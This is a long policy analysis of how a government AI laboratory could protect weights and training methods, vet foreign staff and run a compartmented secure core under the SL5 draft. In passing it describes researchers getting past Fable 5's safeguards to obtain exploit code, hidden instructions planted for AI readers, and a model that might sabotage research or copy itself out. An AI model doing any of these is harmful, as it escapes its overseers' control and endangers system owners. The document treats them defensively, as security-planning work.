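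Experts still disagree about how many people need access to the weights themselves. Some of RAND's experts insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a limited connection, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Those numbers are small for a national laboratory, so the weights can probably stay in the core without disrupting most people's work.

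Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some methods are worth more than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

Situational Awareness treats the choice as a matter of timing. Aschenbrenner wants methods protected "starting yesterday" and thinks weights will matter most as AGI approaches, although defences for them take years to prepare. This makes sense if a stolen method stays useful while today's weights soon go out of date. If so, a laboratory that waited for a dangerous model before closing its core would already have lost some of what it wanted to protect.

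Specifying the thief resolves much of the disagreement. A terrorist group that can't train a large model gains a great deal from stolen weights but almost nothing from methods. A state with good engineers but too few chips gains a lot from methods, because they let it do more with each chip. Halving the computing needed every eight months amounts to roughly a threefold gain a year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the yearly growth in training computing at about fivefold. A rival that stole every method but couldn't get more chips would keep up with the threefold gain but fall behind on computing. The theft would be a serious loss, but it wouldn't let such a rival match the United States for long.

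Secrecy about methods also has a practical limit. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that people move between AI companies all the time and take secrets with them. If the cleared core hired from those companies, its new staff would bring many secrets that their former colleagues already knew. Brundage adds that compartments leave fewer people looking at each research problem, which may slow progress.

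### How quickly rivals catch up

Recent evidence suggests that many leads last months, not years. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. Once customers could see that long reasoning worked, rivals knew to try it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a competitive reasoning model, in January 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

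DeepSeek's low costs are weaker evidence than they seem. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, an earlier model, but that figure excluded prior research and experiments. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Good methods helped DeepSeek a great deal, but it also had the hardware to use them.

Rivals can also copy a model through distillation. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek did this with o1, according to AI Frontiers. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that major Chinese developers had harvested outputs from American models through proxy networks and fake accounts. The chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to this copying, but they were arguing for tougher measures, and evidence of harvesting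 doesn't show how much of a finished model's ability came from it.

Even a perfect defence of the weights doesn't prevent distillation, which Brundage thinks is hard to stop without making the product less useful. The designer should therefore add the best model's outputs in bulk, particularly its reasoning, to the inventory as a tenth asset.

The most striking recent case concerns hacking. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model is free to download, and the chairmen say anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The comparison can't show whether Zhipu relied on its own research, copied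 outputs or stolen methods. Either way, holding back the American model gained about five months in this field.

Protecting a model quickly matters more when the laboratory's lead is short. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that a thief who wants to reach the frontier has to take a model while it is still internal, because waiting for its release means staying months behind. The weights therefore need their strongest protection from the day training starts to produce something useful. If the laboratory applies full controls only when it announces a model, it may already have lost most of its lead.

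### A rule for sorting assets

Secrecy is worthwhile when it saves more of the laboratory's lead than it costs in delay. Suppose an asset gives the laboratory a lead of *L* months over its main rival. Let *a* be the chance that the rival obtains it if the annex has it, *c* the chance if only the core does, and *D* the number of months by which closing it delays the laboratory's own work. The asset belongs in the core if

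*L* × (*a* − *c*) > *D*

If a training recipe is worth six months and keeping it in the core cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 20%, secrecy saves 2.4 months on average, which justifies a delay of one month but not three. For a list of settings worth one month, the same reduction saves only about 12 days. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the chances of theft precisely. The rule still helps in comparing assets, because to apply it the designer has to consider how long each secret will last and who will have to wait for it.

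Anything that would directly help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack or break into vital systems stays in the core, even if the laboratory is only slightly ahead of others. Staff should divide each asset into parts before deciding which belong in the core, since only a small part may be dangerous or valuable. Each decision needs an expiry date so that the core doesn't fill up with information that is no longer secret.

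Under this rule, weights and their intermediate copies go in the core, because few people need them directly. New data recipes and rules for training at scale also go in the core, while settings for older models and most small experiments go to the annex. Training code is harder to place because it is valuable and easy to steal, but most engineers use it every day. Restricting it to the core would cause little delay only if those engineers worked there too, and the core would then include many more people than those who need the weights.

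If an annex researcher tests a published change to a model's architecture and finds that it doesn't help, that negative result should stay open. A rival could repeat the test in days, and colleagues need to know so that they don't waste time on it. But if the core spends weeks of computing on a large model and learns that a method which works in small models fails at scale, the core should keep the result. Only a developer with a similar cluster could find that out, and the knowledge might save that developer months. Wording can matter too. Reporting that a method fails may be harmless, but adding that it fails unless the data is in a certain order gives away the solution.

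A complete archive of failed experiments is worth far more than its entries taken separately. If Denain and Wu are right that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, much of the rest went to finding out what to do and what to avoid. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that needs protection and that no single fact reveals. Annex staff could therefore ask whether anyone has tried a particular idea, but shouldn't be able to download the whole archive.

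Suppose testers discover that a new model can break into a widely used piece of software. The parts of this finding should be classified separately. The working attack belongs in the core because a criminal could use it immediately. The prompts that produced it belong there too, because they would help anyone with access to a similar model. The judgement that the model has crossed a danger threshold would be much less useful to a thief, although rivals could learn from it that the ability is achievable and that this model is worth stealing.

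Annex researchers need that judgement to know what they are working with, and officials may need it to prepare for other countries to reach the same ability, possibly within months. Anthropic published a judgement of this kind in 2025, saying it couldn't yet rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections against helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It explained the new safeguards without publishing a method for making such weapons. A split laboratory could do the same after a review of the wording.

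The software's maintainers need more than the judgement, because they can't repair a flaw without knowing what it is. The core has to send them the technical details quickly and privately, even if none of them has a clearance. Once most users have installed the repair, the details are much less dangerous and the laboratory can reconsider whether to keep them secret. The prompts should stay in the core for longer, since someone might use them to find another flaw.

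## Deciding who gets which access

Once a laboratory has decided what belongs in the core, it has to decide who may go in. A government could admit only citizens, only people who hold a clearance, or citizens along with nationals of listed allies. Or it could vet each person individually and check most closely those whose jobs would let them do the most harm. A laboratory can also combine these rules, since someone who asks a model questions doesn't need the same checks as someone who can copy its weights.

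### Four admission rules

A citizens-only rule is the cheapest and quickest. The laboratory checks a passport, but learns nothing about its owner's debts, contacts or past conduct.

A clearance also requires citizenship, and it adds an investigation. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that a government agency must first sponsor the candidate for a job that needs classified information. Officials then judge the person against 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence, finances and drug use. They keep no blacklist of countries. Dual citizens are eligible whatever their other country is, and the government-wide rules no longer require them to give up a foreign passport, which some departments required before 2017.

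A clearance can also be refused for reasons unrelated to foreign governments, such as current marijuana use, which is generally incompatible with a clearance even in states where it is legal. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the drug rules may deter experts in places like Silicon Valley. It also reports that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information can take from six months to over a year. A laboratory that admitted only cleared staff would have to find other work for recruits awaiting clearance.

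A list of allies would suit a project like Aschenbrenner's, in which several democracies pool their work. Each government could investigate its own citizens and share the results, and an American laboratory would probably learn more about a British applicant this way than it could alone. Without those investigations, though, the list is as crude as a citizens-only rule, because it would admit a heavily indebted engineer from a listed country and exclude a reliable one from an unlisted country.

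Vetting people individually is the most flexible way to decide access, but it takes the most work. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes three levels of vetting. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would go through a closer review of their foreign ties. The few who could move a model's raw weights or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks afterwards.

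Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five grades in their draft standard for the highest level of AI security. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and the top two grades add interviews with the employee and with referees. Staff must report foreign contacts from the third grade up and give notice of travel from the fourth. Those in the fifth also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The laboratory rechecks people every 18 months in the lowest grade and every 13 months in the highest. These intervals are close, so most of the extra protection would have to come from the interviews, the restrictions and closer monitoring.

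### An invented laboratory of 1,000 people

The number of people each rule excludes depends heavily on how much of the laboratory it covers. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 staff, of whom 700 need only ordinary access, 250 use unreleased models and 50 can move weights. Foreign nationals make up 40 percent of each group.

A citizens-only rule for the whole laboratory would exclude 400 people. It would exclude 120 if it covered only the upper two groups, and 20 if it covered only those who can move model weights.

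Comparing the other rules requires a few more invented figures. Suppose half the foreign nationals come from listed allies, officials refuse a clearance to 10 percent of the citizens, and individual vetting excludes 10 percent of the citizens and 20 percent of the foreign nationals.

| Rule | People excluded if it covers all 1,000 | If it covers the upper 300 | If it covers the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
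| Citizens only | 400 | 120 | 20 |
| Clearance holders only | 460 | 138 | 23 |
| Citizens and nationals of listed allies | 200 | 60 | 10 |
| Individual vetting | 140 | 42 | 7 |

Applying the strictest rule to the top 50 excludes 23 people, while applying the mildest to the top 300 excludes 42. A government that wants to keep foreign talent therefore gains more by keeping the restricted group small than by arguing over which rule to use.

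But the groups in this example depend only on access to models. Training methods are also worth protecting, and many more people need to know them. If 150 of the ordinary staff worked with secret training recipes, the laboratory would have to move them into the restricted groups, and a citizens-only rule for those groups would exclude 180 people instead of 120. Some employees are also harder to replace than others. The 20 foreign nationals who can move weights might include the only person who understands part of the training system.

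### Deemed exports

Export law already limits what foreign staff may see, and it defines foreign staff differently from the clearance system. The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology that could also have military uses. They treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule that the export is to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

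Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under these rules. An Indian citizen with a green card can receive controlled technology on the same terms as an American, but normally can't get a clearance. If 100 of the 400 foreign nationals in the hypothetical laboratory had green cards, the deemed-export rule would apply to only the other 300.

Whether a job needs a licence depends on what counts as a release. According to the Law Review essay, giving someone direct access to the weights is probably a release, because the weights and the architecture together are the whole working model. A person who only types questions and reads the answers sees neither. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system, explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing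 as a service outside the regulations. The essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat ordinary use of a hosted model as a release.

Just Security argues that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology, whatever the status of the model itself. If a foreign employee tests whether an unreleased model can help with a chemical weapon, and it can, the employee may have received information that needed a licence.

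In a government laboratory, clearance rules would already cover classified material. Export rules would probably matter most in the annex, where non-citizens might use technology that is controlled but not classified. Open work would be simpler because these rules exempt software that is widely available.

### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign staff under these rules for decades. They use technology control plans, written documents that set out who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

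AI laboratories would have to change the part about records, because an ordinary company logs only who opened which file, and a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask an internal model and what it answers. These logs would soon contain some of the laboratory's most dangerous material, so the laboratory would have to keep them in the core.

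For the screening, Just Security points to a test in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the separate rules for military technology. Under section 126.18, nationality alone doesn't bar a person from defence technology. The section allows certain transfers if the employee has a clearance from the host government, or if the employer screens for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on.

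A laboratory that borrowed this test could judge people by what they do instead of by their nationality, but in practice the difference might be small. Almost any Chinese researcher whose parents still live in China has continuing contact with Chinese citizens, and many visit regularly. Unless reviewers distinguished a weekly call home from a relationship with an official, they would exclude much the same people as a ban on Chinese nationals would.

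Screening also doesn't remove the need for a licence. The civilian rules have exceptions that let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The employer must apply separately for each person and send a résumé. Officials use the résumé to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere, and they can attach conditions to an approval. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until they decide.

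The arms rules are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. This is a problem for an AI laboratory because it can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the civilian or the military rules. Just Security suggests keeping the affected employees out of tests that try to get weapons information from a model, but letting them use the model for other work. In the invented laboratory, some of the 250 people who use unreleased models would be kept out of these tests but would otherwise do the same work.

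### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the government applied a much blunter rule, which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

According to Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

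On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide" or provided it to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement explicitly included deemed exports. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and covered the company's own foreign employees. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

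Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Just Security reports that Anthropic also stopped its own foreign staff from using the two models.

The letter made no exception for allies. A British engineer in London needed the same licence as a Chinese engineer in California, even though, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, warned that the cut-off would encourage other countries to build their own models. On 23 June, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the order.

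Three days later, Lutnick eased the licence requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use Fable 5, the version made for the public, but not Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

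Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In more than 99 percent of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon found.

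None of those commitments concerned nationality. The government was worried about a weak safeguard, which Anthropic repaired to the government's satisfaction. Anthropic never accepted that the weakness was serious, and said that even its much less capable Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, restricting Fable 5 to Americans would have kept very little from foreign attackers.

The episode shows that a rule about foreigners can easily become a rule for everybody when the operator can't tell who is foreign. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship. A planned laboratory wouldn't have this problem, because it would check every employee's nationality before their first day. It could also recruit and arrange work with the restrictions in mind, whereas Anthropic had only an evening to prepare. The 18-day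 shutdown therefore can't show how much a nationality rule would slow a laboratory designed for it. It also can't show how well such a rule prevents theft.

The case of Anthropic's own foreign staff is more relevant, because the company did know who they were. They lost access to the models overnight, but those who had helped build the models still knew how to do it. Similarly, a laboratory that introduced a nationality rule partway through a project would immediately lose the work of the staff it excluded, and they could still take their knowledge elsewhere.

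The order's legal basis was also weak. The Law Review essay doubts that the Commerce Department had the authority to treat chat access as an export, and Rasser calls the question unsettled. A government laboratory would have a stronger legal basis for restricting access, since the government may decide who sees its own classified information. Private companies remain exposed to such orders, because the settlement covered only these two models. Just Security also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether, but left this out of a June executive order after the industry objected.

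### Government help with vetting

A week before Lutnick's first letter, the president had endorsed a gentler approach. He signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026) is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and spies faster. One paragraph requires the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, by early October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and improving protection for data centres.

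The memorandum doesn't give anyone a clearance or specify which jobs need vetting, what would count against a person, or whether foreign staff could pass. Another paragraph orders officials to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on. If the government vetted these experts in advance, as LawAI recommends for such a reserve, a national laboratory could recruit them without the usual wait for vetting.

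Companies have good reason to want the help. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities* that commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past jobs. These checks can't identify someone who is open to blackmail or in contact with a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues have the same doubt about their own five grades, and leave open whether any private vetting is good enough against the most capable states.

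California law makes vetting even harder for the many AI companies based there. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a company shouldn't show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a small set of sensitive jobs.

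Under the first arrangement, an employee could lose a post because of evidence that neither the employee nor the manager had seen. People who fail a clearance investigation can at least appeal. A vetting partnership would need a similar appeals process, because its mistakes would probably affect mostly people with families abroad.

### Coercion and the limits of vetting

Supporters of nationality rules can accept that most foreign researchers are honest and still worry that a foreign government could threaten a researcher's relatives, as former officials told Harris and Harris that China does. Even an honest person with no debts or secrets is vulnerable to such a threat, which may come years after the person has passed every check. Investigators also can't easily examine someone's early life in a country whose government is the suspected adversary.

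*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) acknowledges that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the danger, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. If vetting misses many of them, excluding a whole group with a higher average risk may prevent thefts that interviews would not.

This argument is weak because citizenship is a poor guide to who can be threatened. Many American citizens have relatives in China and face the same pressure, while a Chinese citizen whose close family has moved to California may be safer. Foreign agents can also pose as Americans. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. A citizens-only rule that relied on applicants' documents would admit anyone with a convincing stolen American identity, so confirming who each applicant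 is would protect the laboratory more.

Excluding researchers also deprives a laboratory of talent. Just Security cites a finding that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, though many may be citizens by now. China actively recruits AI researchers, and those an American laboratory turns away may go to work there. Gekker and colleagues add that overly strict vetting can slow research and leave a laboratory dependent on one or two people.

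A second invented calculation shows how much depends on the difference in risk. Take the 50 people who can move weights, 20 of them foreign nationals. Suppose a foreign state has a 1 percent chance of recruiting any given foreign national in a year and a 0.2 percent chance for a citizen, and that each case is independent. The chance that it recruits at least one of the 50 is then

1 − 0.99²⁰ × 0.998³⁰ ≈ 23%

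Suppose also that good vetting halves each person's risk, and that the laboratory could find citizens to replace everyone it excluded.

| Who can move weights | Chance of at least one recruit in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 people, 20 of them foreign | 23% |
| The same 50, vetted | 12% |
| 25 people, 10 of them foreign, not vetted | 12% |
| 50 citizens, not vetted | 10% |
| 25 people, 10 of them foreign, vetted | 6% |
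| 50 citizens, vetted | 5% |

On these figures, vetting staff and halving the number who can move weights would be almost as safe as vetting staff and admitting only citizens. But if foreign nationals were 20 times as likely as citizens to be recruited, instead of five times, the smaller mixed group would have about a 20 percent chance of including a recruit, while the chance for the vetted citizens would stay at 5 percent. Nobody can measure that ratio well, and it probably differs greatly between Canadian and Chinese citizens.

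Given the uncertainty, the strict rule of requiring citizenship makes sense for people who can move weights. A single recruit among them could take the whole model, while the rule would exclude 20 people in the invented laboratory. Extending it to everyone who uses an unreleased model would exclude another 100, most of whom only need to ask the model questions. Individual vetting makes more sense for them, with licences where the law requires them and a ban on weapons tests for anyone who can't get a licence.

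## Running the cleared core

A laboratory still has to limit each vetted staff member to the access it granted them. Someone allowed only to query a model shouldn't be able to physically reach the servers that store its weights, or get another team's secrets from an AI assistant.

The most detailed plan for enforcing such limits is the SL5 standard, a draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote it for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. This first version mainly covers buildings, chips and other things that take years to arrange.

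### What the standard requires

Under the standard, every machine and desk connected to the protected network sits in a Red Zone, a sealed area with no wireless devices and normally no windows. Other offices in the same building may be Black Zones, which have no connection to that network. The network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the weights and any work that uses them directly, including training, running the model and interpretability.

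| Part of the core | Main requirements | Threat | Unfinished or costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Construction to SCIF rules, interlocking doors, soundproofing, radio shielding | Intruders, eavesdroppers, spies who read the signals that equipment gives off | Construction takes years; a company's certificate for its own building may not mean much |
| Network | No outside connection; two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites | Hackers, and a hidden flaw in one maker's device | Long-distance links may still be open to the most capable states |
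| Weight Enclaves | One site each, approved code only, a slow outgoing connection | Theft of the weights | Training across several sites may be impossible, or may depend on encrypted drives that staff carry between them |
| Chips | Built-in keys, memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links, tamper protection | A hacked server or a physical attack on the chip | Chips on sale in 2026 fall short |
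| Staff | Five vetting grades, escorts, two people for any operation on weights | Disloyal or coerced insiders | Private vetting may be too weak |
| Incoming data | A separate staging area, automatic screening, human review of anything suspicious | Poisoned training data, hidden instructions to AI models | Nobody can reliably detect a sophisticated attack |

A government laboratory could solve some of these problems more easily than a company. It could use real clearances and government building inspectors, and buy encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for government users and their contractors. But it would have to use much the same chips as everyone else. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and that commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks. A buyer who wants stronger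 protection has to ask for it before the designers finish the chip.

Current chips also can't stop an attack that combines permitted operations. Even if each step in a program is harmless and approved, a particular sequence of those steps might copy out secret data.

Compartments are hard to keep apart inside one training cluster. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the chips exchange so much data that ordinary internal barriers and inspection are less useful than in other data centres. An intruder who takes over the systems that manage the cluster may also be able to spread across it. Giving each compartment its own cluster would be safer, but a laboratory that divided 100,000 chips equally among five compartments could use at most 20,000 for one training run.

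The escort rule might be the hardest to follow. Only people in the highest vetting grade may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Because every desk on the network is in a Red Zone, the rule also covers researchers who never handle weights. In the invented laboratory of 1,000 people, the 50 who can move weights would each have to spend all day escorting five of the 250 who use unreleased models. The laboratory would probably have to vet all 300 to the highest grade instead. Later wording attributed to the SL5 Task Force refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, and a rule limited to those would affect far fewer people.

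### One researcher's day

Dr. Pruitt is an invented researcher who works on post-training and belongs to a single compartment. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how long their controls take, so the times here are guesses.

At nine she leaves her phone and watch in a locker and goes through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Guards may also search her bag when she leaves, a measure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce at their fourth security level. Together these steps take about 20 minutes a day. She loses more time because, at the fifth level, staff may not work on secret methods from home. If she has an idea on Saturday, she has to wait until Monday to work on it. She also can't stay late alone, because of the two-person rule.

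Her first task is to test a new way of rewarding the model's answers. She can try it on a smaller, lower-risk model outside the Weight Enclave, where the standard allows code that hasn't passed a full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment. The test should take little longer than it would at an ordinary company. This allowance is the standard's most useful concession to researchers, since most of their experiments are small.

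Security rules slow down researchers testing ideas on the laboratory's best model. The enclave's chips run only code that reviewers have tested and cryptographically signed. Two people must approve any operation on the model's weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest vetting grade. The enclave also bans interactive coding, in which a programmer types a line, sees the result and types the next.

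If a bug takes six attempts to fix and each review takes two hours, Pruitt needs a day and a half to fix what she might otherwise fix in a morning. Some bugs will appear only in the enclave, because small models don't always behave like large ones. The laboratory could reduce the delay by approving a program once and letting staff change its settings within fixed limits, but reviewers would have to make sure that no permitted setting makes the program copy out weights.

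By the afternoon the job is running and she wants to check its progress. Scores are easy to send out. Ten thousand readings of 20 bytes each come to 200 kilobytes, which would take half an hour even at 400 kilobytes an hour, the limit in one of RAND's arrangements. Records of the model's internal activity are much larger. If the model had 100 layers, and each produced 16,384 two-byte numbers for every word it read, a full record for one word would be 3.3 megabytes and take about eight hours to send. She would have to analyse it inside the enclave, using approved code.

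The standard does not specify what the speed limit should be, and the right one depends on how many people share the connection. If 250 people shared 400 kilobytes an hour, each could read only about 270 words of the model's answers per hour. Allowing each person 100 kilobytes an hour, or roughly 17,000 words, would bring the total to 25 megabytes an hour. A thief who used the whole connection to steal 500 gigabytes of compressed weights would still need more than two years.

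If 10,000 AI agents each sent out as much text as one person, the connection would have to be 40 times faster, and the same thief could take the weights in three weeks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the best model send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. This would greatly reduce traffic, but those models might carry out the plan badly.

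Pruitt then suspects that the training data is causing a problem, and wants to ask someone in the data compartment. At the second of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' levels, her manager asks the other team's leader, who decides what to pass on. At the fourth level, two members of the other compartment have to approve the answer. A transfer system marks her copy so that investigators could trace a leak to her, and re-encrypts it with her compartment's keys. At the fifth level, her question goes through administrators who are allowed to know that a request exists but not its technical content, so they can't tell her if she has asked the wrong team.

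If each exchange takes two days, a question and two follow-ups take six days. The people who write and check the answers lose time too. Software also tracks what the person who asked does with an answer, and if she uses it in a report, the report inherits the restrictions. Over months, many ordinary documents could become restricted this way, and someone would have to review them before anyone could share them again.

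Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth level also includes canary traps, which are slightly different versions of a secret that reveal who leaked it. Their examples include altered training recipes and settings. Such alterations seem risky in a research laboratory, because a researcher who relied on an altered setting could waste an expensive training run. Varying the wording of a document would be safer.

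Late in the day, Pruitt asks for an open-source software library released that week. Before she can use it, staff have to receive it in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems and screen it. The screening is meant to prevent attacks like one in 2022, when attackers slipped a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and stole sensitive data from the systems it infected. A familiar library might take a day to approve and an unfamiliar one a week, and each update would need another check.

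Papers and datasets go through the same screening, because text can contain hidden instructions for an AI model that reads it. Nobody can reliably detect such attacks, so reviewers will probably delay a lot of harmless material and still let some attacks through.

### What companies already do

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, decision makers from AI laboratories are working with national security leaders, chip providers and others to identify obstacles to SL5. Some companies already have parts of such a system. Anthropic's 2025 account of its stronger protections lists the limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. OpenAI has used something close to compartments. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company restricted some projects to named staff, who had to check that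 a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

Such rules depend heavily on people following them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). In October the company disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A hidden microphone can easily record a conversation about a training method, though it can't capture weights. The soundproofing and device bans in a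 Red Zone would make such recording much harder.

After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI also began monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. The SL5 draft acknowledges that a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out, but leaves measures specific to these risks to a later version. A core that followed the current draft would therefore also need this kind of monitoring.

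### Company weights at Los Alamos

The government already has some experience hosting a company's model. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain the American nuclear arsenal, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

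OpenAI doesn't want anyone at the laboratory to copy its model weights, and the laboratory doesn't want its questions about weapons to reach OpenAI. The laboratory can meet both concerns by bringing the weights in and letting nothing out. But OpenAI's engineers then can't examine faults remotely, and each new model needs another delivery, so users may often work with an older version.

Los Alamos needs the weights and the software that runs them, but not the methods used to train the model. The deployment therefore shows that a weapons laboratory can give its researchers a company's model to use. It provides much less evidence about developing a new model there, which would also involve the training code, the failed experiments and the people who understand them.

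CSIS also warns about putting AI and nuclear work close together. Classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but the research and support systems around them are less restricted. A hacker looking for commercial AI secrets there might also find information related to nuclear weapons. Even if the hacker wanted only the AI secrets, officials could mistake the intrusion for spying on the arsenal and respond much more forcefully. Fear of that response might deter some attackers, but the mistake could also turn an ordinary theft into a crisis. A designer who wanted to use an existing weapons laboratory for its guards and secure buildings would have to accept this risk or put the AI core on a separate site.

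CSIS adds that attackers may target a laboratory's partners when the laboratory becomes too hard to break into. OpenAI keeps its own copies of the model weights it supplies, and stronger security at Los Alamos doesn't protect those copies.

### AI assistants that cross compartments

Compartments control which files people can open and which colleagues they can talk to. An AI assistant can bypass both controls if it was trained on, or can search, material its user is not allowed to see.

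In RAND's story of Dr. Chen, she belonged to a compartment called SUMMIT, and the training recipe was in another, ALPINE. If one of her SUMMIT colleagues asks a coding assistant trained on the whole laboratory's code to finish a function, the assistant might fill in a setting from ALPINE's recipe. There would be no trace in the file logs, because the colleague hasn't opened an ALPINE file, and people in both compartments may be unaware that a secret has leaked.

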